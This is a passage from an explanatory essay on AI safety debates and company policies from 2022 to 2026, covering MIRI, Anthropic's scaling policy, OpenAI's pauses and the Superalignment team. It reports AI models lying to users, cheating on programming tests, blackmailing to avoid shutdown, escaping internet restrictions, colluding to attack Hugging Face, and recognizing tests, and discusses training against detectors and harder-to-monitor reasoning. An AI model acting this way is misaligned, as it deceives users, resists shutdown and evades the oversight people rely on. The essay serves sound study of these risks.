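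Soares left alignment research off his list because he doubted that companies or regulators could tell whether it was making progress. This was a considerable change from ten months earlier, when MIRI had wanted companies to publish their alignment plans partly so that outsiders could persuade them to fix bad ones.

Readers of *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policies*, the forum version of his assessment, argued about whether Anthropic had promised to pause. One cited Habryka's objection that Anthropic was confident it could put the listed security measures in place, so the policy named no finding that would stop it. The promise to define level 4 was also loose, since Anthropic could satisfy it by publishing a post. Another reader replied that a conditional pause is supposed to work this way, because a company has a reason to prepare early if doing so means it never has to stop.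 A prediction market gave a 35% chance that Anthropic would have to pause for at least a month, which made the critic somewhat less sure.

The critic's deeper worry was that governments would copy these policies into law and let companies continue until someone proved a model was dangerous. In other high-risk industries, the company has to prove its product is safe. The defender mostly agreed but saw a problem, since researchers may be able to get evidence about a stronger model only by building it.

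### MIRI turns to governments

By then MIRI had changed its own work. In December 2022 Soares did not think a global pause was realistic, but during 2023 MIRI's main policy goal became an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Malo Bourgon, who became MIRI's chief executive in October 2023, explained in 2024 that it had lost hope of a technical solution arriving in time and had gained some hope in public opinion.

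GPT-4 and its predecessor had impressed some of MIRI's staff more than they expected. In a poll that autumn, the median estimate among its researchers was nine years until AGI. The public had also reacted better than MIRI expected. Yudkowsky's article was the most visited page on *TIME*'s website for a week, and the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. At a US Senate forum that Bourgon attended, the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened by asking everyone for their probability of doom.

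If governments were not ready for a moratorium, MIRI wanted them to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to shut down a dangerous project or the whole field later. It still thought policy work was very unlikely to succeed, but more likely than anything else it knew of. Yudkowsky and Soares thought people should not attempt alignment at their present level of intelligence. They wanted to enhance human intelligence first, for example by running a copy of a human brain on a computer, and leave alignment to the smarter people who resulted.

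One MIRI staff member disagreed, expecting research to be MIRI's greater strength in the long run. He or she thought MIRI would gain more by persuading decision-makers at the laboratories with technical work than by hoping for major regulation within three years. A commenter on the forum announcement predicted that MIRI would fail in politics but would discourage people from doing technical research. Another commenter had hoped for a while that MIRI would make this change.

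### Anthropic drops its pledge

Sixteen companies agreed to publish conditional safety policies at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve had done so, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The policies provided a basis for laws in California, New York and the European Union, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI.

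In version 3.0 of its policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the whole industry should do from what Anthropic will do, and has an appendix on competitors. The company also promised a public Frontier Safety Roadmap and regular Risk Reports, some of which outside experts would review.

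The roadmap lists goals in areas such as alignment and the prevention of misuse. Anthropic hoped that announcing them would act as a "forcing function" on its departments, which have to work together to reach them. By April it had met two goals, launching some ambitious research projects and finishing an internal report on how changes to its data retention could improve its safeguards. Later that month, Anthropic let the trust that appoints much of its board request outside reviews of the Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. The changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four further versions by 8 July.

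The roadmap is in some ways closer to what MIRI asked for in 2022 than the original policy, because it says what the company intends to work on. But a company can miss a goal and carry on, whereas under the old policy a missing safeguard was a reason to stop. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic had broken promises that many people relied on when making important decisions. He saw flexibility as the new version's basic design principle.

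### Shah's case against commitments

Rohin Shah, by then head of AGI alignment and safety at Google DeepMind, had argued before version 3.0 appeared that Anthropic should never have used such strong language. Speaking for himself, he compared making a commitment to tying oneself to a mast. Research keeps changing what the best action is, so he thought this was a bad idea even if the commitment held, and he did not think it would.

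He gave the example of training data. Two or three years earlier, he said, many people wanted to train models on more writing about alignment so that the models would be better at helping with it, but researchers would now rather filter that writing out. A company that had committed to the first policy would be doing the opposite of what its own experts recommend. He thought even a promise to share information with outside evaluators could backfire, because some of that information concerns weapons of mass destruction and the evaluators may have worse security than Google.

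Shah's team usually plans three months to five years ahead. It asks what problems the models of that period are likely to raise and whether it will be ready for them. If not, the company might slow down, pause or go to governments. The team does not try to work out how to align a superintelligence before doing anything else. This approach is nearly the opposite of what MIRI wanted, and it makes sense only if problems appear gradually enough to prepare for each in turn.

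He had noticed that later versions of Anthropic's policy removed many uses of the word "commit", and he approved. Critics had called Google's first policy weak because it never used the word, but he thought it gave the public a more accurate idea of what Google would do. For that reason, he trusted Google's statements more than Anthropic's or OpenAI's.

Instead of promises, Shah wanted outside experts to spend a lot of time inside the companies and report what they found, much as central banks supervise commercial banks. He also liked scorecards that compare the companies' actual practices in detail. A fixed rule cannot be adjusted for new evidence, and he expected clever people under pressure to find a way around it.

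Version 3.0 supports his prediction that a company can get out of a commitment when it wants to. But a written promise lets outsiders see when the company has broken it. Mowshowitz could make his complaint only because Anthropic had put the pledge in writing. Inspectors would see more than readers of policies do, but only if the company lets them in or a law requires it to. Shah's own team at Google DeepMind advises but has no veto, and if Google's chief executive disagrees, the chief executive decides. Shah thought it unhealthy to see this as a contest between the safety team and the company. He is in a good position to judge his colleagues, unlike most of the people who want commitments.

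### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI's conditional safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, committed it to pause development of any model that presented a "Critical" risk while it developed further safeguards. In August 2026 the company said that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached that level in cybersecurity. It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reported that the company's largest planned run was still on hold while it gathered more evidence of alignment from smaller runs. OpenAI added that much other work on Astra would stay paused until it met stricter security rules, and that safety and alignment work would move to the new systems first.

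According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI had never before paused any of its development over safety concerns. The pause seems to count against Shah's view, since the company had named a threshold in advance and stopped at about the time it thought a model might have crossed it. But OpenAI's agents had also attacked another company, Hugging Face, in July. OpenAI said the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the attack, though the attack had shown how urgent they were. Nobody can tell how much the written rule contributed to the pause. The pause was also short, and OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

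That month the heads of the companies themselves began to call for a slower pace. Amodei proposed a slower pace and independent evaluators inside AI companies, which is close to what Shah had recommended, and Altman and Elon Musk publicly supported him. The companies had still not agreed on basic standards for the evaluators by 23 September, when InfoCom published the Greek report *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026).

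OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models again, after an agent got through a gap in its internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. OpenAI also cancelled the release of a different model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems as saying that Astra was worse than its predecessor in two ways: it was not always honest with users about what it had done, and it continued with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

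Shah had allowed for this. He thought most testing immediately before release was a waste of effort, since a company can judge a model's abilities from the previous one. But he made an exception for tests of a model's inclination to misbehave, which small changes late in training can alter greatly. Altman described the cancellation as a normal business decision about a model that users would not have liked, so it is weak evidence of what OpenAI would do if a dangerous model were popular.

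Mowshowitz suggested that Anthropic, which was ahead at the time, should reciprocate by holding back its next top models until the end of the year unless OpenAI released a major upgrade or somebody else caught up. The April 2023 request was meant to draw this kind of conditional offer from the companies themselves. Anthropic did delay the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks, but said the decision was independent of any safety incidents.

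These pauses would not have met MIRI's standard. Soares had asked for an indefinite halt with progress as the exception, but the companies stopped for weeks at a time and expected to resume. The pauses did show that a leading company can stop some of its training while its rivals continue, which many people had doubted in 2023.

### Safety cases and a limit on superintelligence

On 29 September OpenAI proposed new guidelines for reinforcement learning, built around the *safety case*, a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The aviation and nuclear industries rely on safety cases. A developer that had to make one before continuing a training run would carry the burden of proof, as Soares's readers had wanted. Leike had said in 2022 that developers always carry this burden, but OpenAI had not turned his rule into a procedure.

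The guidelines cover training for alignment, containment and monitoring. Developers should avoid rewarding a model for cheating on its tasks. They should also limit how often it may recognize that it is being tested, and block it from going further if it exceeds that limit. They should keep tamper-proof records of its actions, and a live monitor should be able to pause a run before the model does harm. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* quotes the company as calling safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceding that it would struggle to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft. The guidelines do not cover what happens once people start using a model, inside or outside the company.

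By 18 November OpenAI had gone further. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release. It now trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. In September Mowshowitz had not been sure the proposal would be enough, but he thought a full version would be far ahead of existing practice. The company still reviews its own evidence, with oversight from a committee of the nonprofit's board. Soares had proposed independent actuaries so that nobody would have to rely on a company's review of its own evidence.

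OpenAI was less consistent about what governments should require. On 9 September its head of global affairs called for mandatory national safety rules in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). Two weeks later the company proposed international technical standards, but InfoCom reported that it did not intend them as a system of licences, compulsory pre-release testing or model approval. Each government would decide whether to put the standards into law. The two positions are compatible, but the second left out the international enforcement MIRI wanted. OpenAI was firmer on fully autonomous self-improvement, saying that nobody should pursue it "unless and until it can be done safely", as quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*.

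Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, then proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. They argued that even a perfectly aligned system could escape human control if it became far more capable than people can understand. They said society should set the limits, and could raise them as people came to trust safety techniques more or as human abilities grew. Companies would have to show that their safeguards were adequate each time a model was about to cross a limit. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (1 December 2026), which relays TechCrunch's reporting, says that OpenAI published the proposal hours after Amodei presented his own ideas for laws on the pace of development.

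OpenAI wanted to base the limits mainly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is on average as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. It is closely related to the loss that developers reduce in training:

perplexity = e^loss

If the loss falls from 2.08 to 1.95, perplexity falls from 8 to about 7. In 2023, Anthropic had already suggested using the same kind of loss to track effective compute.

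But Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A company could keep a model's perplexity above the limit and still make it much more capable by training it to reason, which is the sort of evasion Shah expects under any fixed rule. OpenAI therefore wanted to combine perplexity with other tests, and to make a company's ability to monitor its model the main condition for crossing the first limit. It had found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable.

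OpenAI also said that it had lost ground to competitors because of its own pause, and that it had made such choices without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. It presented shared limits as a way to avoid penalizing the more careful company. It did not specify how to enforce them or what role governments would play.

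## The attempt to have AI do alignment research

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to carry out the part of its 2022 plan that MIRI disputed most. Leike led it with Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist. The team had four years to solve the main technical problems of aligning a superintelligence, an AI system much smarter than people. OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then.

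OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) admits that the company had no way to stop a superintelligent AI from going rogue and still did not expect RLHF to provide one. OpenAI therefore planned to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and run it on a great deal of computing power to find a solution.

To align this first researcher, the team would use scalable oversight and study how its good behaviour carried over to tasks that nobody could judge. The team would also automate the search for bad behaviour and for suspicious patterns inside the model, and train misaligned models to check whether its methods detected them. In a footnote, OpenAI wrote that solving the problem included convincing other researchers that it was solved. This was a clearer standard of proof than Leike had given in December 2022.

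### What the team would automate

Leike explained the plan to Filan in the podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike*. He wanted to hand AI one kind of task after another until it did 99% or more of the work. He still expected the rest of the industry to automate ordinary machine learning experiments, so his own team would concentrate on other tasks, such as deciding which experiments would improve scalable oversight.

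He did not think the system needed long-term goals. It could read a finished paper and suggest what to try next, and people could judge the suggestion without waiting years to see where it led. Filan doubted that a system could choose the next experiment well without keeping the whole problem in mind. Soares had made a similar objection to Karnofsky.

Leike also described how OpenAI could find out whether an assistant was too dangerous to use, which the 2022 plan had not explained. Researchers would measure how well a model could tell consistent lies, copy itself off the company's computers or persuade an engineer to help it escape. They would compare the results with how much the model helped with alignment research. Such tests could give OpenAI a definite reason to stop, provided the model did not hide its abilities.

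The computing power mattered more to this team than to most because it would run the AI researchers doing the team's work. Leike argued that automation would favour alignment even if both fields gained equally, since alignment had far fewer people. Wasil had estimated that OpenAI had about 30 alignment researchers and 100 working on capabilities. If each group gained the equivalent of 1,000 AI researchers, alignment would have nearly as much labour as capabilities, 1,030 against 1,100. But OpenAI would have to give both groups the same number of chips. If it divided the chips in proportion to their existing staff, the ratio of alignment to capabilities labour would stay the same.

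### The reaction to the announcement

Many critics welcomed OpenAI's promise but objected to its plan. In *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, Mowshowitz praised the resources but argued that a human-level alignment researcher would be an AGI, and would be as able to make AI more powerful as to do alignment research. Connor Leahy, who ran the AI company Conjecture, feared that the first such system could get out of control before anyone got it to work on safety. Leike answered that a system about as smart as people is much easier to align than a superintelligence. Leahy called this a sensible point and asked how OpenAI would keep the system at human level.

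Leike gave a partial answer in a long comment under Mowshowitz's post. He wrote that language models had been moving rather slowly through the range of human ability, with GPT-4 better than some people and worse than others at many tasks. He expected a period when models would be very useful for alignment research, as long as they were sufficiently aligned.

Mowshowitz also compared the plan to a game of telephone. If people align one AI, which aligns a second, which aligns a third, each step may pass on old flaws and add new ones. Leike replied that people take only an idea from the earlier AI. They can use a better method it has found to retrain the same model from the start, so they need not inherit its faults. He compared this to writing compilers, which translate code into instructions for a computer. Programmers wrote the first simple compiler by hand and used it to build better ones.

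He added that if the smartest people could solve alignment, an AI as smart as them could too, and if they couldn't, no human plan would succeed anyway. The argument is sound about ability, but an AI that can solve the problem may still give its developers a false solution. Leike agreed that an AI could gain power by doing alignment research in bad faith, so he thought his team's main job was to align such an AI.

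Leike also replied to the worry, which Yudkowsky had raised in 2022, that training against a detector teaches a model to evade it. He thought the harm depended on how much information developers get from the detector. If they submit one model a week and get a yes or no, they learn at most one bit a week. Picking the best-looking of 1,000 models uses about ten bits, since ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish 1,024 cases. Scoring a model throughout its training uses far more. Developers can therefore use a detector fairly safely to investigate a fault, but training against it is much riskier.

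Habryka summed up the plan as hoping that the AI would figure it out. He wanted OpenAI to admit that it would be extremely hard to tell whether it had succeeded, and that AI might become dangerous long before it was useful for safety research. He also expected the team to work mostly on things that would soon make money. Leike said some of the work would make money soon, but most of it probably wouldn't.

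The psychologist Geoffrey Miller wanted OpenAI to promise to abandon capabilities research if it had not solved alignment within four years. Liron Shapira, a technology executive, at first called the announcement awesome. Later that month he published an opinion piece, *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead*.

On MIRI's side, Yudkowsky had asked how Leike would recognize failure, and Soares later gave more general reasons for doubt in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*. He argued that most research that helps people direct an AI also helps them make it more powerful, and that AI would probably become powerful before people could direct it. Without a mature science of AI, he thought it would be prohibitively hard to build an organization that could reliably tell real solutions from fake ones. He also repeated MIRI's argument about the first critical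 try.

### Weak supervisors and strong students

In his review, Mowshowitz wrote that if he had to pursue such a plan, he would start by trying to get a less capable system to align a more capable one. Collin Burns and colleagues on the OpenAI team published an experiment along these lines in December 2023, on what they called *weak-to-strong generalization*. They could not yet study people supervising a superintelligence, so they had small models supervise a large one.

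They started by training a small model to do a task, using correct answers. This weak supervisor then labelled new examples and got some of them wrong. The researchers trained a much larger model, the student, on these faulty labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on correct labels to find the best result it could reach. They scored the student as follows:

performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) ÷ (best result − supervisor)

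Suppose the supervisor is right 60% of the time and the large model reaches 90% when trained on correct labels. A student that only copies its supervisor scores 60% and recovers none of the 30-point gap, while one that scores 75% recovers half of it.

When a model at about the level of GPT-2 supervised GPT-4 on language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap. The researchers then changed the training so that GPT-4 could keep an answer it was confident of when its supervisor disagreed. With this change, it recovered nearly 80% of the gap and performed about as well as GPT-3.5. Simple training on the weak labels worked much worse for predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer, recovering only about 10%.

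Yudkowsky had warned that a model trained on human judgments also learns the judges' mistakes. GPT-4 learned some of its supervisor's mistakes but corrected many others, so the experiment counts against the strongest version of that warning. It supports Leike's hope that a capable model already knows much of what its trainers want and needs only a rough indication. However, the method worked worst at predicting people's preferences, which was the task closest to alignment and is the job of the reward models that Leike had relied on in his 2022 reply to critics.

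Burns and colleagues pointed out ways in which their experiment might be easier than the real problem. GPT-4 was trained on a great deal of human writing about the tasks, whereas nobody has written about abilities that people lack. Future models may also be better at imitating human errors than GPT-4 was at imitating GPT-2's. GPT-4 had no reason to mislead GPT-2, its supervisor, so the experiment could not test MIRI's main objection.

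### The missing computing power

OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team in May 2024, ten months after announcing it. Sutskever left the company, Leike resigned two days later, and OpenAI moved the roughly 25 remaining members to other work. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that the team had never received anything close to the promised amount. His half-dozen anonymous sources said OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused the team's requests for more chips.

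One source said nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 5% a year for four years, or just 1% or 2% at first, with most of it in the fourth year. Most of the sources said the problem got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Altman, the staff rebelled and Altman returned. Another said it had existed from the start. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions, but Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had taken second place to "shiny products".

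Leike had counted on chips being easier to get than people, while Wasil had doubted that OpenAI would shift its effort towards alignment, and Soares had doubted that it would keep its word. The result showed that Wasil and Soares were right about the company. According to one of Kahn's sources, the shortage also held back the team's more ambitious experiments, so the team's short life is little evidence of whether the approach could have worked.

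Altman and Brockman replied to Leike that they would keep raising their safety work to match each new model. Kahn understood their plan to focus much more on testing models under development than on methods for far more powerful ones. Leike moved to Anthropic, and Transformer later described him as leading the Alignment Science team there. Others who had worked with him also still supported having AI do alignment research. *Superalignment*, from a former OpenAI researcher's *Situational Awareness*, agreed that existing techniques would not work on superhuman systems but was optimistic that people would "muddle through".

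### The case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. *IABIED Book Review* quotes their main claim, that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. The book devotes several pages to superalignment. In an online supplement, *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, they wrote that Anthropic now seemed to consider superalignment a central part of its strategy.

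Their main argument is that no AI is both able to solve alignment and safe to ask. An AI of merely human ability could not solve it, and an honest one would say so. An AI that could solve it would have to surpass humanity's geniuses, but people should not build such an AI, and cannot trust it, until they have solved alignment themselves.

Their secondary argument is that people could not recognize the right answer anyway. Researchers already disagree about which plans are good, even though everyone involved is human, nobody is trying to fool them and they have years to think. A developer that keeps rejecting an AI's proposals until it finds no more flaws may end up with a proposal too complicated for the developer to see its flaws. A developer could also notice that an AI is proposing bad plans without knowing how to make it stop.

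Yudkowsky and Soares told a story to show how this could go wrong. A young AI regularly tells its developers that it will betray them when it matures. The developers blame alarmist writing in its training data and train it to stop saying such things. By the end, they have practically taught it to deceive them. Yudkowsky and Soares found this all too plausible because they thought the companies were already ignoring obvious warnings.

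The claim that a human-level AI could not solve alignment is the weakest step in the main argument. In 2022 Soares would have started to like the odds if two hundred people had been making a hundred unrelated attempts, and a company with a human-level AI could run far more than two hundred copies of it. Even Mowshowitz, who expected OpenAI's plan to fail, had seen no strong evidence that a lack of intelligence was holding alignment research back, since only hundreds of people worked on it. By 2025, however, MIRI had concluded that people were not smart enough to attempt alignment, which also rules out an AI that is only as smart as they are.

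The forum writer joshc disputed the same step in *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*. He thought an AI takeover was plausible but rejected Yudkowsky's confidence in it. In his view, developers need AI agents they can trust with research tasks that would take a person a year, but these agents do not have to be smarter than every genius. He granted that thousands of them might together outthink any one person, but asked why a thousand copies of a trustworthy researcher would suddenly want to take over.

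He then described a process in which each generation of AI builds a slightly more capable successor and checks that it is trustworthy, so no system has to align one vastly smarter than itself. As AI systems do more work that people cannot judge, they also spend more effort on judging it. Under this plan, the safety of the last system depends mostly on the safety of the first.

A commenter who shared MIRI's view doubted both the first step of this chain and the later ones. Claude still cheated on hour-long programming tasks, so nobody yet had an AI that could be trusted with a year of research. Each later step could also fail. If alignment survives a step 98% of the time, it survives ten steps 82% of the time and fifty steps 36% of the time. Retraining each model from scratch with better methods, as Leike had proposed, might repair some of the damage, but only if somebody noticed it.

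The commenter also suspected that new abilities bring new kinds of problems. A model that has learned not to make up facts is not much better at avoiding flattery, and experience with the first problem may not help it oversee the second. The commenter compared this to computer security, where engineers keep fixing holes while adding features that open new ones.

The two also disagreed about recent tests of OpenAI's models. The commenter thought the tests showed obvious scheming, another term for deceptive alignment. Joshc found that the models had misbehaved only rarely in most of the tests. He also found that a model in an Anthropic experiment resorted to blackmail much less often after he removed an instruction that more or less told it to do anything to achieve its goals. One of the researchers behind the OpenAI tests corrected a detail but agreed that current models did not scheme consistently.

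Boaz Barak of OpenAI also responded to the book, and liked its honesty, in *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*. He had already written in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) that an "AI scientist" would not solve AI safety, which is one of the book's conclusions. But he saw alignment as getting systems to comply robustly and reasonably, and considered detecting failures more important than preventing them. On that view, developers never need the brilliant and untrustworthy AI that worries Yudkowsky and Soares.

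In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic, criticized one of the book's central arguments. His approach is to control what AI systems want and what they can do, well enough that people can safely use the systems' labour. In an earlier essay that joshc recommended, Carlsmith conceded that his account mainly broke the problem into parts and did not solve it.

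A reader commenting on *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* quoted a more general reply to such proposals from Yudkowsky and Soares. They argue that an AI people can safely test does not see a realistic chance to kill everyone, whereas the AI that matters does. In *Won’t there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?* they compared alignment to submarines, which became reliable only after many early ones had sunk. They did not think humanity could risk learning about alignment that way. Joshc and Leike hope to move from safe tests to real use in steps small enough that none is very dangerous, but nobody has yet taken the steps that would show whether they can.

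### Leike's case in January 2026

In January 2026 Leike updated his argument in the essay *Alignment is not solved*, adding in the subtitle that it increasingly looks solvable. He wrote that he had grown quite nervous in early 2025 because developers were using much more reinforcement learning, which some researchers expected to produce models with hidden goals, and the results looked bad. OpenAI's o3 lied a lot, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on programming tests, and most of the models he discussed were willing to blackmail people to avoid being shut down.

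By the end of the year he thought Anthropic had the problem under control for now. His main evidence came from automated audits, in which an AI agent receives a scenario, such as the model being about to be shut down, and tries to get the model to misbehave. Another model then judges what happened. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September, behaved much better than the models from May, and Claude Opus 4.5 did better still in November. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored about as well as Opus 4.5.

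Anthropic used simple fixes to stop the blackmail and similar behaviour, adding examples of good conduct, some new reinforcement learning tasks and artificial data for its reward model. From Sonnet 4.5 onwards, the rate of such behaviour fell to essentially zero in its tests. Leike noted that someone could also quite easily train an equally capable evil version of Claude.

The models might only have learned to recognize a test, so Anthropic checked for this using methods that inspect a model's internals. It found and removed training data that had made Opus 4.5 much more aware of being tested. The final model was less aware of being tested and also behaved better. Leike concluded that this awareness had some effect on the scores but did not explain most of the improvement. He could not say whether the same was true of other companies' models.

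These results are evidence against the prediction that more reinforcement learning would make models behave steadily worse. They do little to show whether Leike or MIRI is right, because MIRI had never expected models to stop behaving well before the sharp left turn. Leike called aligning superhuman systems the hard problem and wrote that it remained unsolved. He expected that once people could no longer understand what a model was doing, their work would resemble improving a score on a test they could not read or fully trust.

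But he thought people only had to build a model that could solve that problem for them. It had to be as good as they were at alignment research, and aligned enough that they would trust it more than themselves to do this research well. He expected them to be able to follow its work because it would be in their own field. His goal was still that of the Superalignment team, but now he could point to models that did part of the job. Claude wrote almost all of his team's research code, ran routine experiments and did most of the reading of test transcripts. It had also passed the interview in which applicants to the team propose research ideas.

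A footnote gives a rough idea of how much this helped. In an informal poll, managers in alignment research said they would give up 10% to 25% of their staff to keep their AI tools. If 90 people with the tools do the work of 100 without them, each gets about 11% more done. If 75 do, each gets about a third more done. These gains are useful but far smaller than the tenfold or hundredfold increase Leike had described in 2023.

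Leike also reported that his team had spent much of 2025 on tasks that are hard and lack a clear measure of success, and had made little progress. Alignment research is such a task. He hoped to get around this problem by starting with areas where researchers can measure progress, including weak-to-strong generalization, where they can use the formula from the 2023 experiment. If the models lacked good judgment about what to try, they could try many things and repeat the most interesting experiments several times.

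Other researchers were even more hopeful. Transformer reported that Adrià Garriga-Alonso had left his job in AI safety because he thought current methods would be enough. David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, had lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. But Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the nonprofit Redwood Research, told Transformer that many things would start breaking down once models were "qualitatively very superhuman".

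### Mistakes that every copy makes

A commenter on Leike's essay thought he had overlooked a bigger problem than whether models have good judgment. The commenter argued that science is reliable mainly because different people make different mistakes and correct each other, and less because individual scientists have good judgment. If one model or a few closely related ones do most alignment research, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and no independent researcher will catch them.

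Suppose five reviewers each have a 20% chance of missing a serious flaw in a safety method. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five miss it is about 1 in 3,000. If the five are copies of one model with the same blind spot, the chance is still 20%. Repeating an experiment many times, as Leike suggested, removes random errors but not errors from a shared blind spot.

The commenter added that people could not solve this by checking only the difficult decisions. A model that writes a new program makes dozens of small judgments, such as which results to plot and which patterns to mention, and any of them could introduce a subtle bias. The commenter also expected these judgments to get worse as models surpass human ability, because they will have less human work to learn from.

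The objection doesn't require a model with bad intentions, so it would still hold if Yudkowsky and Soares were wrong about deception. It also weakens Leike's evidence, since one model conducts his audits and another judges them. Using models from several companies would help, although they were trained on much of the same text. The best protection is to keep enough people doing independent research, which limits how much of the work AI can take over.

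### The study and the incident of summer 2026

In August 2026, Anthropic tested automated researchers more directly by giving them ten target failures to work on and comparing their ideas with those of 28 people. The test suits the kind of research Leike wanted to automate first, in which somebody has already identified the problem. It is a much better test of an AI researcher than a poll of managers, though 28 people are a small sample of the field.

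Even a clear win for the AI in such a comparison would not settle the dispute with MIRI. Leike expected models to become good at this work while they were still safe. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that people could recognize the solution to a problem that nobody has solved, and a list of known failures cannot test whether they could. The test Karnofsky proposed to Soares in 2023 was harder, since it required research beyond the current frontier. Correlated errors are hard to find with such a list, because it would not include a blind spot shared by the models and their developers.

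The month before, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR investigated and found that agents meant to be isolated from each other had worked together. OpenAI established only afterwards that its own agents were probably responsible.

Both sides had predicted something like this. Soares's "Deep Deceptiveness" had described an AI that gets around its developers' barriers while working on the task they gave it. OpenAI had expected failures to appear while they were still survivable, as this one did. The incident also led to changes, although some of the readers who criticized the plan in 2022 had doubted that companies would take a warning seriously. But OpenAI did not notice quickly that its agents had started doing something else together. That is bad news for automated research in particular, because a laboratory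 that hands its research to thousands of agents has to catch such behavior quickly.

OpenAI also reported that its newest model's reasoning was harder to monitor. Developers read the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, partly to catch plans it does not mention in the answer. Yudkowsky and Soares had allowed that very lucky developers might spot an untrustworthy AI this way. Leike's plan depends on monitoring much more, because he expects people to be able to read and understand what a human-level AI researcher is doing. He and MIRI both thought that monitoring would eventually become harder, but they disagreed about whether a model could first do enough alignment research to replace monitoring with something better. Monitoring had begun to get harder while people were still directing that research.
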